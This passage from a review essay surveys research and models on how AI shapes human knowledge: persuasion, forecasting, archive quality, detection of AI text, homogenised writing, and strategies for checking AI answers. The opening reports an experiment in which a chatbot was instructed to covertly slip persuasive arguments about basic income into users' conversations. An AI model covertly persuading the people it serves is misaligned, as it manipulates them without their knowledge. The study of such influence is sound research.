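The chatbot made its covert arguments about basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on work and money and so should come up often, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

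The arguments also had little effect on people who did receive them, so rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that these people's attitudes shifted by about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the shift after an open conversation. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. In a separate test of attitudes to social media, an effect shrank from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD in three weeks.

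People who used the covert version were also somewhat more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would therefore risk losing users. But the volunteers knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, and training a model to persuade might have worked better.

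This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's minds about subjects they seldom discuss with it, but much weaker evidence about the questions people actually ask. A village doctor who asks which drug to prescribe has raised the subject himself and wants an answer, so he is more like the volunteers judging faces. There is also no agreed right answer on basic income, so the experiment could show whether opinions changed but not whether they became less accurate.

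### Have forecasters picked up the models' errors?

Forecasts are useful for studying accuracy outside the laboratory because they can be checked against what happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, which is worse than the 0.08 for the users' combined forecast but better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

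The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". If that were right, asking a second model would do little to catch the first one's mistakes.

The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. All forecasters share the same outcome, so their errors correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, if two people each toss a coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 60%, and half of the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.96 although their forecasts are independent. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people using the same questions and measure.

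Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users' forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models.

That result is weak evidence that no influence exists. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The later forecasts date from about February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and had good reason to ignore models less accurate than themselves. A further comparison found that people's errors in different subject areas resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT but not afterwards. That comparison covered only five subject areas, too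 few to support a conclusion.

### A strategy that outlasts the machine

Good ideas can also pass from an AI to people, and from them to others who never saw the AI. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* tested this in an experiment with 1,155 people. Participants moved through networks of linked nodes, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so they usually settled for moves worth 200.

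A machine-learning program found the best strategy within five minutes of training on 1,000 networks. The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves. The players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones.

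| | Groups that began with machines | Groups of people only |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the best strategy to the end | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Had it for a while and lost it | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Found it late, without machines | – | 1 of 15 |
| Never had it | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy. In the last generation, four steps removed from the machines, players in the mixed groups still scored about 230 points more on average than those in the human-only groups. Many understood the strategy as well as copying it. When asked how they played, about 30% to 50% of the mixed-group players in each generation after the first described accepting losses on purpose.

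The six groups lost the strategy through imperfect copying, which is a particular danger when a generation has only eight players.

The visible scores probably explain much of the success. In the second generation, 90% of players learned from a machine, compared with about 38% if they had chosen at random. Rogers' copiers see no scores, and doctors often have little information about how well a colleague's prescriptions work. The experiment also used a task with a fixed best strategy, and the program learned from the task rather than from what people had written. It therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but not that they would preserve a language model's true answers and drop its false ones.

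The strategies people could pass on were also limited. In pilot studies, players found easy strategies without help from machines, but those that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for them to learn. Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples come from board games, which also give players a definite score. The researchers cite evidence that people play Go better since AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that chess grandmasters have learned ideas from an AI by studying a few examples.

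### Fewer questions in public

What people learn can reach the next model, or a stranger with the same problem, only if somebody records it. The best-known evidence about this link comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable websites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general decline in online discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Kallel and El Louadi add that activity has kept falling since, to levels last seen years earlier.

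A fall in the number of questions is a poor measure of how much new knowledge the site has lost. Suppose a forum gets 100 questions a week, 80 of which are already answered in its archive. If AI removes 25 of those 80, the archive loses only repeats. If it removes 25 questions at random, about five new problems a week go unrecorded. The loss may be closer to the first case, because a programmer whose chatbot can't solve a new bug still has a reason to ask in public. But experts who used to answer easy questions may stop visiting, which could leave the hard ones unanswered.

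Some of the missing discussions may just have moved to private chats, in which case the public record would shrink even though the knowledge still existed. If a programmer works out a fix in a private chat and the AI company trains on that chat, its next model may be able to provide the fix, but other programmers can get it only by asking that model. Rival companies would not have it.

People may also use the time AI saves them to find out other things. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which customer-support staff solved problems faster with AI and professionals wrote faster and better. If these workers spent the extra time on harder problems and published the results, public knowledge could grow. The studies don't show whether this happens, because they measured productivity rather than what people shared.

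### How much new writing comes from AI?

Estimates of how much new text AI writes depend on detectors, which are programs that look for signs of machine writing. One of them, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a language model. In published tests, it identified over 95% of AI texts and mistook fewer than 1% of human texts for AI.

Even such low error rates distort estimates of small shares. Suppose AI wrote 20 texts out of 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones would find 19 of the 20 but also flag about ten human texts, giving an estimate of 2.9% instead of 2%. If AI wrote 300 of the 1,000, the detector would flag 285 of them and seven human texts, giving an estimate of 29.2%, close to the true 30%. Estimates of a large share are therefore more reliable than estimates of when AI writing first appeared.

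Texts that people and AI write together are a harder problem for detectors. Nobody has systematically tested how the detector Binoculars handles them, and a person who edits a chatbot's draft may produce something that no detector recognises. Word counts can reveal some of AI's influence on writing. In *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean essay on why AI-assisted writing looks alike, Lee (2026) describes Juzek's study of news articles in 34 languages. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 words that AI overuses most became more common in 26 of the languages. The average increase was 15%, while a set of comparison words became 4.5% less common. The words could have spread because journalists used AI or because they picked up its vocabulary from reading.

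Even a perfect detector would not measure the share of fresh data, because it would count text like the village doctor's leaflet as human writing.

### Ideas that become more alike

Experiments on variety usually compare people who write or think up ideas with AI to people who do so alone. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), by de Rooij and Biskjaer, combined 19 such studies, with 61 separate measurements, and found that people who used AI produced more similar work. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity follows a bell curve in both groups, a random similarity score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

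The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that suggestions for improving public transport converged more than lists of unusual uses for a paperclip.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. They found signs that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI. They call both findings tentative because few studies covered either question. Most of the research concerns text, so the results may not apply to other media, such as music.

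AI can improve individual pieces of work while making them less varied as a group. Lee describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which 293 people wrote short stories. Readers rated stories as 8% more novel when the writers could get up to five ideas from AI, but those stories were more similar to one another than stories by people who wrote alone. Writers therefore have little reason to give up the help, and readers can't detect the loss of variety from a single story.

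Switching to another model may not restore much variety. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When Wenger and Kenett adjusted the models to choose words more randomly, the sentences stopped making sense.

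Convergence also depends on what people are trying to achieve. In an experiment by Jo and Raghavan that Lee describes, people rewarded for differing from others produced more varied writing as a group than people rewarded for quality alone. Those rewarded for differing used AI just as much, but copied fewer of its sentences and used it more to correct or develop their own ideas. Most schools and employers reward quality without checking whether everyone's work looks the same.

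### Writing styles in 880,000 texts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, and later published the work in *Nature Human Behaviour*. For three large collections, they scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month. They then tested whether this variation changed after ChatGPT's release, and whether the share of texts that Binoculars flagged as AI writing helped predict later variation.

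| Collection | Texts | Variation after ChatGPT's release | Did the AI share predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | Began to fall | Yes |
| Abstracts of computer science papers | 80,238 | Fell nearly three times as fast as before | Yes |
| Local news on Patch | 379,583 | Dropped suddenly, then fell slowly | No |

The timing fits an effect of AI, but other changes since 2022 could have contributed, such as a change in who writes stories on Reddit. Variation among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT was released. For Reddit, the prediction test used AI shares from the previous 20 months, but the data covered only two years after the release, so the test had little data.

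A rewriting experiment gives clearer evidence of the cause. Sourati and colleagues had three language models rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Where the variance of complexity fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by 21% to 50%. This much-quoted range comes from the experiment, not from the three collections. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance appeared to rise by about 23%, though this was not quite significant.

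The average style shifted as well. Sourati and colleagues took texts by people whose characteristics they knew and ran programs that guess an author's characteristics from the writing. After a model had rewritten the texts, the programs made more mistakes, and these were skewed toward taking younger authors for older ones and Republicans for Democrats. Lee describes a similar shift in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward a Western style.

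### Does a narrower style mean narrower beliefs?

AI rewriting can make style more uniform without changing the content. For example, a model could rewrite 100 doctors' notes in the same smooth prose without changing which drug any of them recommends. In the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, style became more uniform while the content largely stayed the same. They compared the meaning of each text before and after rewriting, using a scale on which 1 means identical, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

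But a score like this covers the whole text, and one changed word can matter more than all the rest. Two pages that are identical except that one recommends drug A and the other drug B would probably get a very high score. The experiment also started from finished texts, whereas people who ask a model for ideas before they write may never have had a different view to preserve. The studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer collected found that ideas converged in meaning as well as in wording.

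People may not believe the ideas they suggest. Someone in an experiment who suggests free buses because the AI mentioned them may not think free buses would work. An opinion paper by researchers at the University of Southern California, which Grimmett describes in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, argues that chatbots are standardising how people think as well as how they write. This is plausible, but the evidence is still indirect. The chat logs that Qiu and colleagues studied record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. Spiro's data on forecasts don't settle the matter either. They show no fall in variation after ChatGPT's release, but the comparison was between the crowd's combined forecasts on different questions, and individual forecasters could have moved closer together without changing that variation.

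To test beliefs directly, researchers would have to ask the same people factual questions over several years, record how sure they were of their answers, and compare those who came to rely on AI with those who didn't. They would also need to score the answers for accuracy, because a study of style can't show whether people are converging on the truth or on a mistake.

### A whole turn of the loop

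None of these studies follows one piece of information around the whole loop outside the laboratory. Glickman and Sharot came closest in the laboratory, but they never trained a second network. Velez and colleagues watched people use a chatbot for months, but the chatbot didn't learn from them. The studies of public text measure what people and models have written but don't trace where any particular belief came from.

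*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes biases as compounding from one generation of models to the next. Findings about the separate links are consistent with this but don't establish it. Suppose a model doubles a bias in its training text, and its users, who had none of their own, take on a quarter of the model's bias. The text they write would have half the original bias, so the bias would shrink with each turn of the loop even though the model amplifies it. If users took on three-quarters, the bias would grow by half each time. Nobody has measured both the model's amplification and the users' uptake for the same belief in real use, and developers also filter and correct training data between generations.

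A study of the whole loop would have to start with a specific false claim that a model makes. Researchers could then count how often people who asked the model repeated the claim in public, check how much of that writing entered the next model's training data, and test whether the next model was more likely to make the same mistake. Outsiders can count public repetitions of the claim and test both models, but only the AI companies can see the private conversations and, in most cases, the training data.

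## Which ways of learning keep collective understanding accurate

In most of the models so far, easy copying gives people less reason to find things out, and the loss of new findings cancels the benefit of copying. A way of learning can avoid this only if it keeps bringing in information from the world as AI use spreads. People can try to do this by choosing when to ask an AI and by checking its answers. Developers can change how often the AI updates or let it investigate for itself, and editors of shared archives can decide what to admit.

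### Deciding whether to ask

Collins and colleagues simulated a rule that lets people ask the AI only when it is at least as likely to be right as they are on their own. A person could choose to follow this rule, or an interface could enforce it by hiding the AI at other times. Under the rule, the simulated people relied on the AI much less, but the share who were right in the long run did not change.

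The antibiotic example shows why. A test is worth 0.70 to the doctor who runs it. Suppose the bacteria have just changed, and the AI is right only 40% of the time. Doctors who follow the rule run tests instead of asking the AI, which gains each of them 0.30. Their results improve the next AI until it is right more than 70% of the time. Doctors who follow the rule then stop testing and ask the AI, and its accuracy falls back toward 70%.

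The rule is good advice for each doctor at every stage, but it doesn't take into account other doctors' need for the test results. In this example, the average payoff is highest, at 0.81, when 38% of doctors test. The AI would then be right 88% of the time, so each doctor who tests would get 0.18 less than one who relies on the AI. Those doctors would keep testing only if somebody changed the payoffs, for instance with the cap on AI accuracy that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar analysed.

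The rule does help people who would otherwise trust the AI too much. Doctors who overestimated its accuracy by ten percentage points averaged a payoff of 0.61, and following the rule correctly would bring them back to 0.70. If using an AI also reduces people's own skill, relying on it less helps them further.

All this assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Collins and colleagues build this knowledge into the simulation, but they cite research in which people misjudged what AI systems can do. Telling people the error rate can help, as it did in Vicente and Matute's experiments with an unreliable diagnostic AI. But a published error rate is an average over many questions, and a doctor treating an infection needs to know how often the AI is currently right about that infection.

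### Checking the answer

In critical social learning, people copy first, check whether what they copied works, and learn for themselves only if it doesn't. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed this in *Critical social learning* as a solution to Rogers' paradox. In their model, this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. It is also evolutionarily stable, so once everybody uses it, no rival strategy can spread. The exceptions are when copying is very inaccurate, when it takes much more effort than learning alone, or when the world changes very fast.

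If *p*<sub>s</sub> is the chance that copying succeeds and *p*<sub>i</sub> the chance that learning alone does, a critical learner ends up right with probability

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

The person is wrong only if both the AI and their own learning fail. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, people who learn on their own succeed 62.7% of the time. With an AI that is right 58% of the time, *p* is 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 84%.

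The AI then learns from these better-informed people, so its next answers also improve. While the world stays the same, only 37.3% of the people who were wrong before each step are still wrong after it. If a change makes everybody's old answer wrong, the share of people who are wrong falls to 37% after one step, then to 14%, 5% and 2%. The table shows the long-run averages the formula gives if everybody checks, leaving out deaths and newcomers.

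| Chance that the world changes at each step | Right when learning alone | Right when asking and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% | 94% |
| 50% | 63% | 77% |

Collins and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated these three rates of change. At every rate, checking raised the share of people who were right, but the increase was smaller when the world changed very fast, because copied answers were then rarely still correct.

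Checking avoids Rogers' paradox because critical learners use what others know and still correct it when it is wrong. They do better as the AI improves, and their corrections improve the AI. But in extensions of Rogers' model where skills build up over generations, or where people copy only their neighbours, other strategies sometimes spread instead.

### How cheap a check has to be

People in that simulation can tell for free whether an answer was right. Le gives the check a cost, *c*<sub>v</sub>. A doctor might ask the laboratory to test only the drug that the AI recommends, and order the full set of tests only if that drug fails. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and finding out from scratch costs *c*, the payoff from checking is

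1 − *c*<sub>v</sub> − (1 − *a*)*c*.

Someone who asks without checking gets *a*. The two are equal when

*a* = 1 − *c*<sub>v</sub>/(1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.3 and *c*<sub>v</sub> = 0.05, this gives 0.93. According to Le's Proposition 2, the population settles at this level with an average payoff of 0.93, compared with 0.70 when nobody checks. The result is stable because extra checking improves the AI, which makes checking less worthwhile, so some people stop. The reverse happens if fewer people check.

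The proposition holds only if a check costs less than *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 here. Without checkers, the AI is right with probability 1 − *c*, and when it is right, a check saves someone the cost *c* of finding out. The expected saving is therefore *c*(1 − *c*), and a check that costs more isn't worth making. The table gives the long-run results for different checking costs when 5% of facts change between AI releases and people write all the text.

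| Cost of a check | Doctors who check | AI's accuracy | Doctors who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 93% | 98% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 86% | 90% | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 71% | 75% | 0.71 |
| 0.21 or more | None (12% test without asking) | 70% | 74% | 0.70 |

When a check takes 0.05 units of effort, checking raises the share of doctors who are right from 74% to 98%, while average effort per doctor, including the checks, rises only from 0.04 to 0.05. Effort rises so little because only about 7% of the checkers find that the AI is wrong, so 5% of all doctors run the full tests, compared with 12% when nobody checks.

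Checking also limits the damage from text that AI systems write directly. If AI systems wrote 60% of the training text, everybody would have to check, but the average payoff would fall only from 0.93 to 0.92.

### Can people recognise a wrong answer?

Le's checkers always notice when the AI is wrong. If they caught only half of its mistakes, and each check still reduced their payoff by 0.05, checking would be worth less. Fewer mistakes would then be corrected, and accuracy and average payoff would settle at 0.86 instead of 0.93. If they caught less than about 24% of the mistakes, checking would reduce their payoff by more than it added, and both would fall back to 0.70.

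Le has not tested the benefit of checking on real users, and the experiments on AI's influence give reasons to doubt it. Vicente and Matute's volunteers followed bad recommendations even though they had a clear rule to check them against. Glickman and Sharot's volunteers underestimated how much a biased algorithm had swayed them. People who don't notice that an AI has misled them have no reason to check its next answer.

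Programmers may do better, because they can run code to see whether it works. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) cites research by GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in which developers accepted only about a third of the suggestions from its AI assistant, Copilot. The developers were selective, but this doesn't show that they caught the mistakes, since a programmer can reject working code for being clumsy and accept faulty code that looks fine.

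What people check an answer against matters as much as how carefully they check it. Le recommends tools that make it easy to compare an answer with its source. Such a tool would reveal that an AI had invented a recommendation or misread the guide, but not that the guide was outdated, because the answer would still match it. For facts that change, people have to check the world directly, or at least use a recently dated source based on a test.

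The person checking an AI's answers must also have enough to lose if they are wrong. In the antibiotic example, the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong prescription. If a doctor feels only half of that harm, while checking and testing remain as much of a burden, the AI's accuracy settles at 75% instead of 93%. Professional liability could therefore keep an AI accurate by giving its users a reason to correct it.

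### How often the AI should update

Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI learns from the population. Updating too rarely left people less well informed, especially in a fast-changing world. But above a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference, so a developer could save money by not exceeding that frequency.

The saturation point depends on how often the AI updates relative to how often the world changes. If the world changes every 100 steps on average, an AI that updates every 10 steps has missed the latest change about 9% of the time, and one that updates every 100 steps has missed it about half the time. If the world changes every 10 steps, the AI that updates every 10 steps has missed the latest change about 50% of the time, and the one that updates every 100 steps has missed it about 91% of the time.

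In the model of AI aggregators by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people agree on when the AI updates quickly. Both results can hold because the updates contain different information. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the truth never changes and that people get evidence only once, at the start. Later updates therefore add no new evidence about the world, only what people have since told one another, which already gives the larger group too much influence. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, the truth changes, people make new discoveries at every step, and no group counts for more than its share.

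Slow updating would do badly in the second kind of world. Suppose resistance to a drug jumps from 20% to 60% and doctors notice at once. An aggregator that keeps half of its old answer in each round (*ρ* = 0.5) closes 88% of the gap in three rounds. One that keeps nine-tenths closes only 27% in three rounds and needs 22 to close 90%.

An AI should therefore update quickly when people report new findings, and slowly when they mostly repeat one another. A medical AI could add laboratory results as they arrive and give much less weight to leaflets and forum posts, though its developers would need to know which documents report a test. Collins and colleagues suggest updating on surprising events, such as snow in Boston in June, but not on expected ones, such as snow there in January. Surprise is useful but not sufficient, because a false rumour is also surprising.

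Faster updates also help less if people don't check the AI's answers. Collins and colleagues tested update schedules only in a population that already practised critical social learning. Le's equations imply that when people who ask the AI don't check its answers, faster updates lead fewer people to test for themselves. If releases came twice as often, so that 2.5% of facts changed between them instead of 5%, the share of doctors who test would fall from 12% to 6%, and the AI would still be right 70% of the time.

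With checkers, the same equations produce a saturation point. If each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.05 and people write all the text, the average payoff stays at 0.93 when up to about 7% of facts change between releases. It falls to 0.89 if 20% change and to 0.80 if half do.

### An AI that investigates for itself

All of these strategies rely on people for new information. Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn directly from the world, and varied how much effort this took and how often it succeeded. When investigating took little effort and usually gave the right answer, people became much better informed, whether or not they checked the AI's answers. Results were worst when investigating took little effort but often gave the wrong answer, because the AI then investigated frequently and kept adopting bad conclusions. People who checked its answers avoided most of this harm.

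An extension of Le's equation shows how investigation by the AI can both remove the paradox and do damage. Suppose that between releases the AI investigates half of all facts, and its conclusions replace whatever people had written. As before, 5% of facts change between releases. If every conclusion is right, the AI's accuracy settles at 90%, even if no doctor ever tests. If only 90% of its conclusions are right, accuracy settles at 81%. In both cases, everyone gains by asking the AI, and the gain lasts because it no longer depends on people who test.

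If only 60% of the conclusions from the AI's investigations are right, its accuracy without human tests would be 54%. Doctors would go back to testing, and 58% of them would have to test to keep the AI right 70% of the time, compared with 12% if it didn't investigate at all. If it investigated only a tenth of the facts, 17% of doctors would have to test. Frequent bad research does more damage because it overwrites more of what people had found out.

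Mathematics is close to the favourable case, because proofs never go out of date and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. An AI can make many failed attempts without harming the record, because the checker rejects them.

These tests measure what models remember rather than how well they investigate, but the same habit would matter a lot in research. If the AI that investigates half of all facts and gets 60% of those right left the old answer in place whenever it failed, its accuracy without human tests would be 85% instead of 54%. If it guessed wrongly in half of its failures and otherwise kept the old answer, its accuracy would be 66%, and asking it would be worth less than the 0.70 a doctor gets from a test. If it guessed wrongly in only a tenth of its failures, its accuracy would be 81%, and asking it would be worth more than a test. Of two AIs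 that are equally good at finding answers, one can therefore help a population and the other harm it, depending on whether they admit failure.

### What goes into the shared record

An archive such as Wikipedia can let people and later AI systems reuse a finding, but it can also preserve a mistake. Nettasinghe and Zhao model an archive together with the people and the AI that learn from it. Their equations follow five quantities: the size and quality of the archive, the skill of the AI, the skill of people, and how often people ask the AI. Moderators control a gate that admits more AI text the more accurate it is. If *a* is the accuracy of the AI's answers, the share they admit is

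*g* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*κ*(*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy at which half the text gets in and *κ* is how sharply the gate separates good text from bad.

Nettasinghe and Zhao chose settings to represent two real archives. For PubMed, an index of medical research, they set *a*<sub>0</sub> to 0.9 because surveyed clinicians wanted at least 90% accuracy before relying on AI. For GitHub, they set it to 0.6. With these values and their choices of *κ*, 12% of the text from an AI that was right 80% of the time would enter PubMed, and 83% would enter GitHub. In the simulations, the PubMed settings led to a higher-quality archive, while the GitHub settings led to a larger archive and a greater improvement in people's skill.

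In the base case, raising *a*<sub>0</sub> from 0.5 to 0.8 made the archive more accurate and the AI trained on it more skilled, but the archive was smaller because it rejected most of the AI's contributions. In the worst case, where AI wrote most of the new text and people learned more from AI than from the archive, everything declined together. People became less skilled and asked the AI more, which put more bad text into the archive.

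Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that a strict gate can prevent this collapse, but they changed more than the gate. Compared with the case that collapses, the case that avoids collapse has five times the rate of human contributions and a 40% lower rate of AI contributions. Those changes probably account for some of the improvement.

Their equations also favour strict gates because they set the AI's accuracy equal to the quality of the archive multiplied by a number below 1, so AI text always lowers the average. For example, suppose human text is 95% accurate, AI text is 80% as accurate as the archive, and the AI submits ten times as much text as people do. Ignoring ageing, quality settles at 32% if moderators admit everything and at 79% if they admit only a tenth of the AI's text. The model can't represent an AI that makes a discovery of its own, which could raise the archive's quality.

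Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the model to Wikipedia, comparing the 33 months before ChatGPT's release with the 33 months after. The estimated effect of human contributors on the number of new pages fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while that of AI rose from almost zero to 0.96. This is weak evidence that AI now writes much of Wikipedia, because they did not identify any AI text. They used page views and the number of active editors as proxies for questions to AI and human skill, respectively. Anything else that changed how new pages relate to views and editors would also show up as an effect of AI.

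A rule against AI text would admit the village doctor's leaflet, because a person wrote it, and might exclude a sound laboratory report that an AI had helped to write. Judging claims by their evidence would exclude the leaflet and admit the report. An editor could require each recommendation in a treatment guide to name the test that supports it and the date of the test. The date matters because editors applying such a rule check text only when it is added, and a true statement can become false later. These requirements would take editors' time and exclude some correct advice from doctors who had no laboratory.

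### Using AI to help or to replace

How people use AI also affects what they add to common knowledge. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

Zhong and colleagues build on Henrich's model of skills, in which everyone copies the most skilled person available. Each learner's new skill is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a long upper tail. The distribution peaks at *α* below the skill of the person copied and has a spread of *β*. They assume that AI reduces both *α* and *β*, so learners do better on average but vary less. A substitute reduces both more than a complement does.

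Progress depends on the best learner rather than the average one. In a group of *N* people who all learn in the same way, the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*.

The table applies this to 1,000 people, with *α* = 6 and *β* = 1 without AI. It uses reductions from Zhong and colleagues, in which a complement lowers *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, and a substitute halves both.

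| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.4 | +1.5 |
| Complement | −4.3 | +2.3 |
| Substitute | −2.7 | +0.7 |

People who use substitutes do best on average at first, but their group's highest skill level grows less than a third as fast as with complements. In one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, groups that adopted complements overtook those that adopted substitutes after 18 generations. The formula also explains their finding that substitutes hold back a large population more than a small one. A larger group has more chances of an exceptional result, so it loses more of them when variety falls.

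People who can learn from anyone still end up using AI as a substitute, because a breakthrough by a complement user is soon available for everyone to copy, and substitute users copy it more accurately. They free-ride on other people's experiments, much as copiers in Rogers' model free-ride on other people's tests.

Zhong and colleagues found that separate groups can prevent this. They divided 1,000 people into three groups. People copied skills only from members of their own group, but could sometimes adopt another group's way of using AI. This gave a group of complement users time to pull ahead, and others then adopted its habits. Over repeated runs, this happened reliably only with very strong boundaries, when more than about 90% of people's encounters were within their own group. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of specialised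 AI models.

Such separation has a drawback that this model omits. It could protect variety in surgical technique, which can always be improved, but it would also delay the news that a drug had stopped working. In the aggregator model of Acemoglu and colleagues, groups that rarely talk to each other are also more vulnerable to a biased AI. Separation therefore makes more sense for methods and ideas than for facts, which people should share as widely and quickly as they can.

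Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that both Henrich's model and their assumptions about AI need more evidence. In experiments, people who used AI produced more similar work, but it hasn't been shown in these experiments that this similarity slows progress over generations. The model also leaves out AI systems that add variety themselves, and the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning enough for people to get further before progress stalls.

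Changing people's incentives may be easier than separating them into groups. In Jo and Raghavan's writing experiment, rewarding people for being different led them to copy less from the AI and develop more of their own ideas, without any separation between groups. This is close to using AI as a complement.
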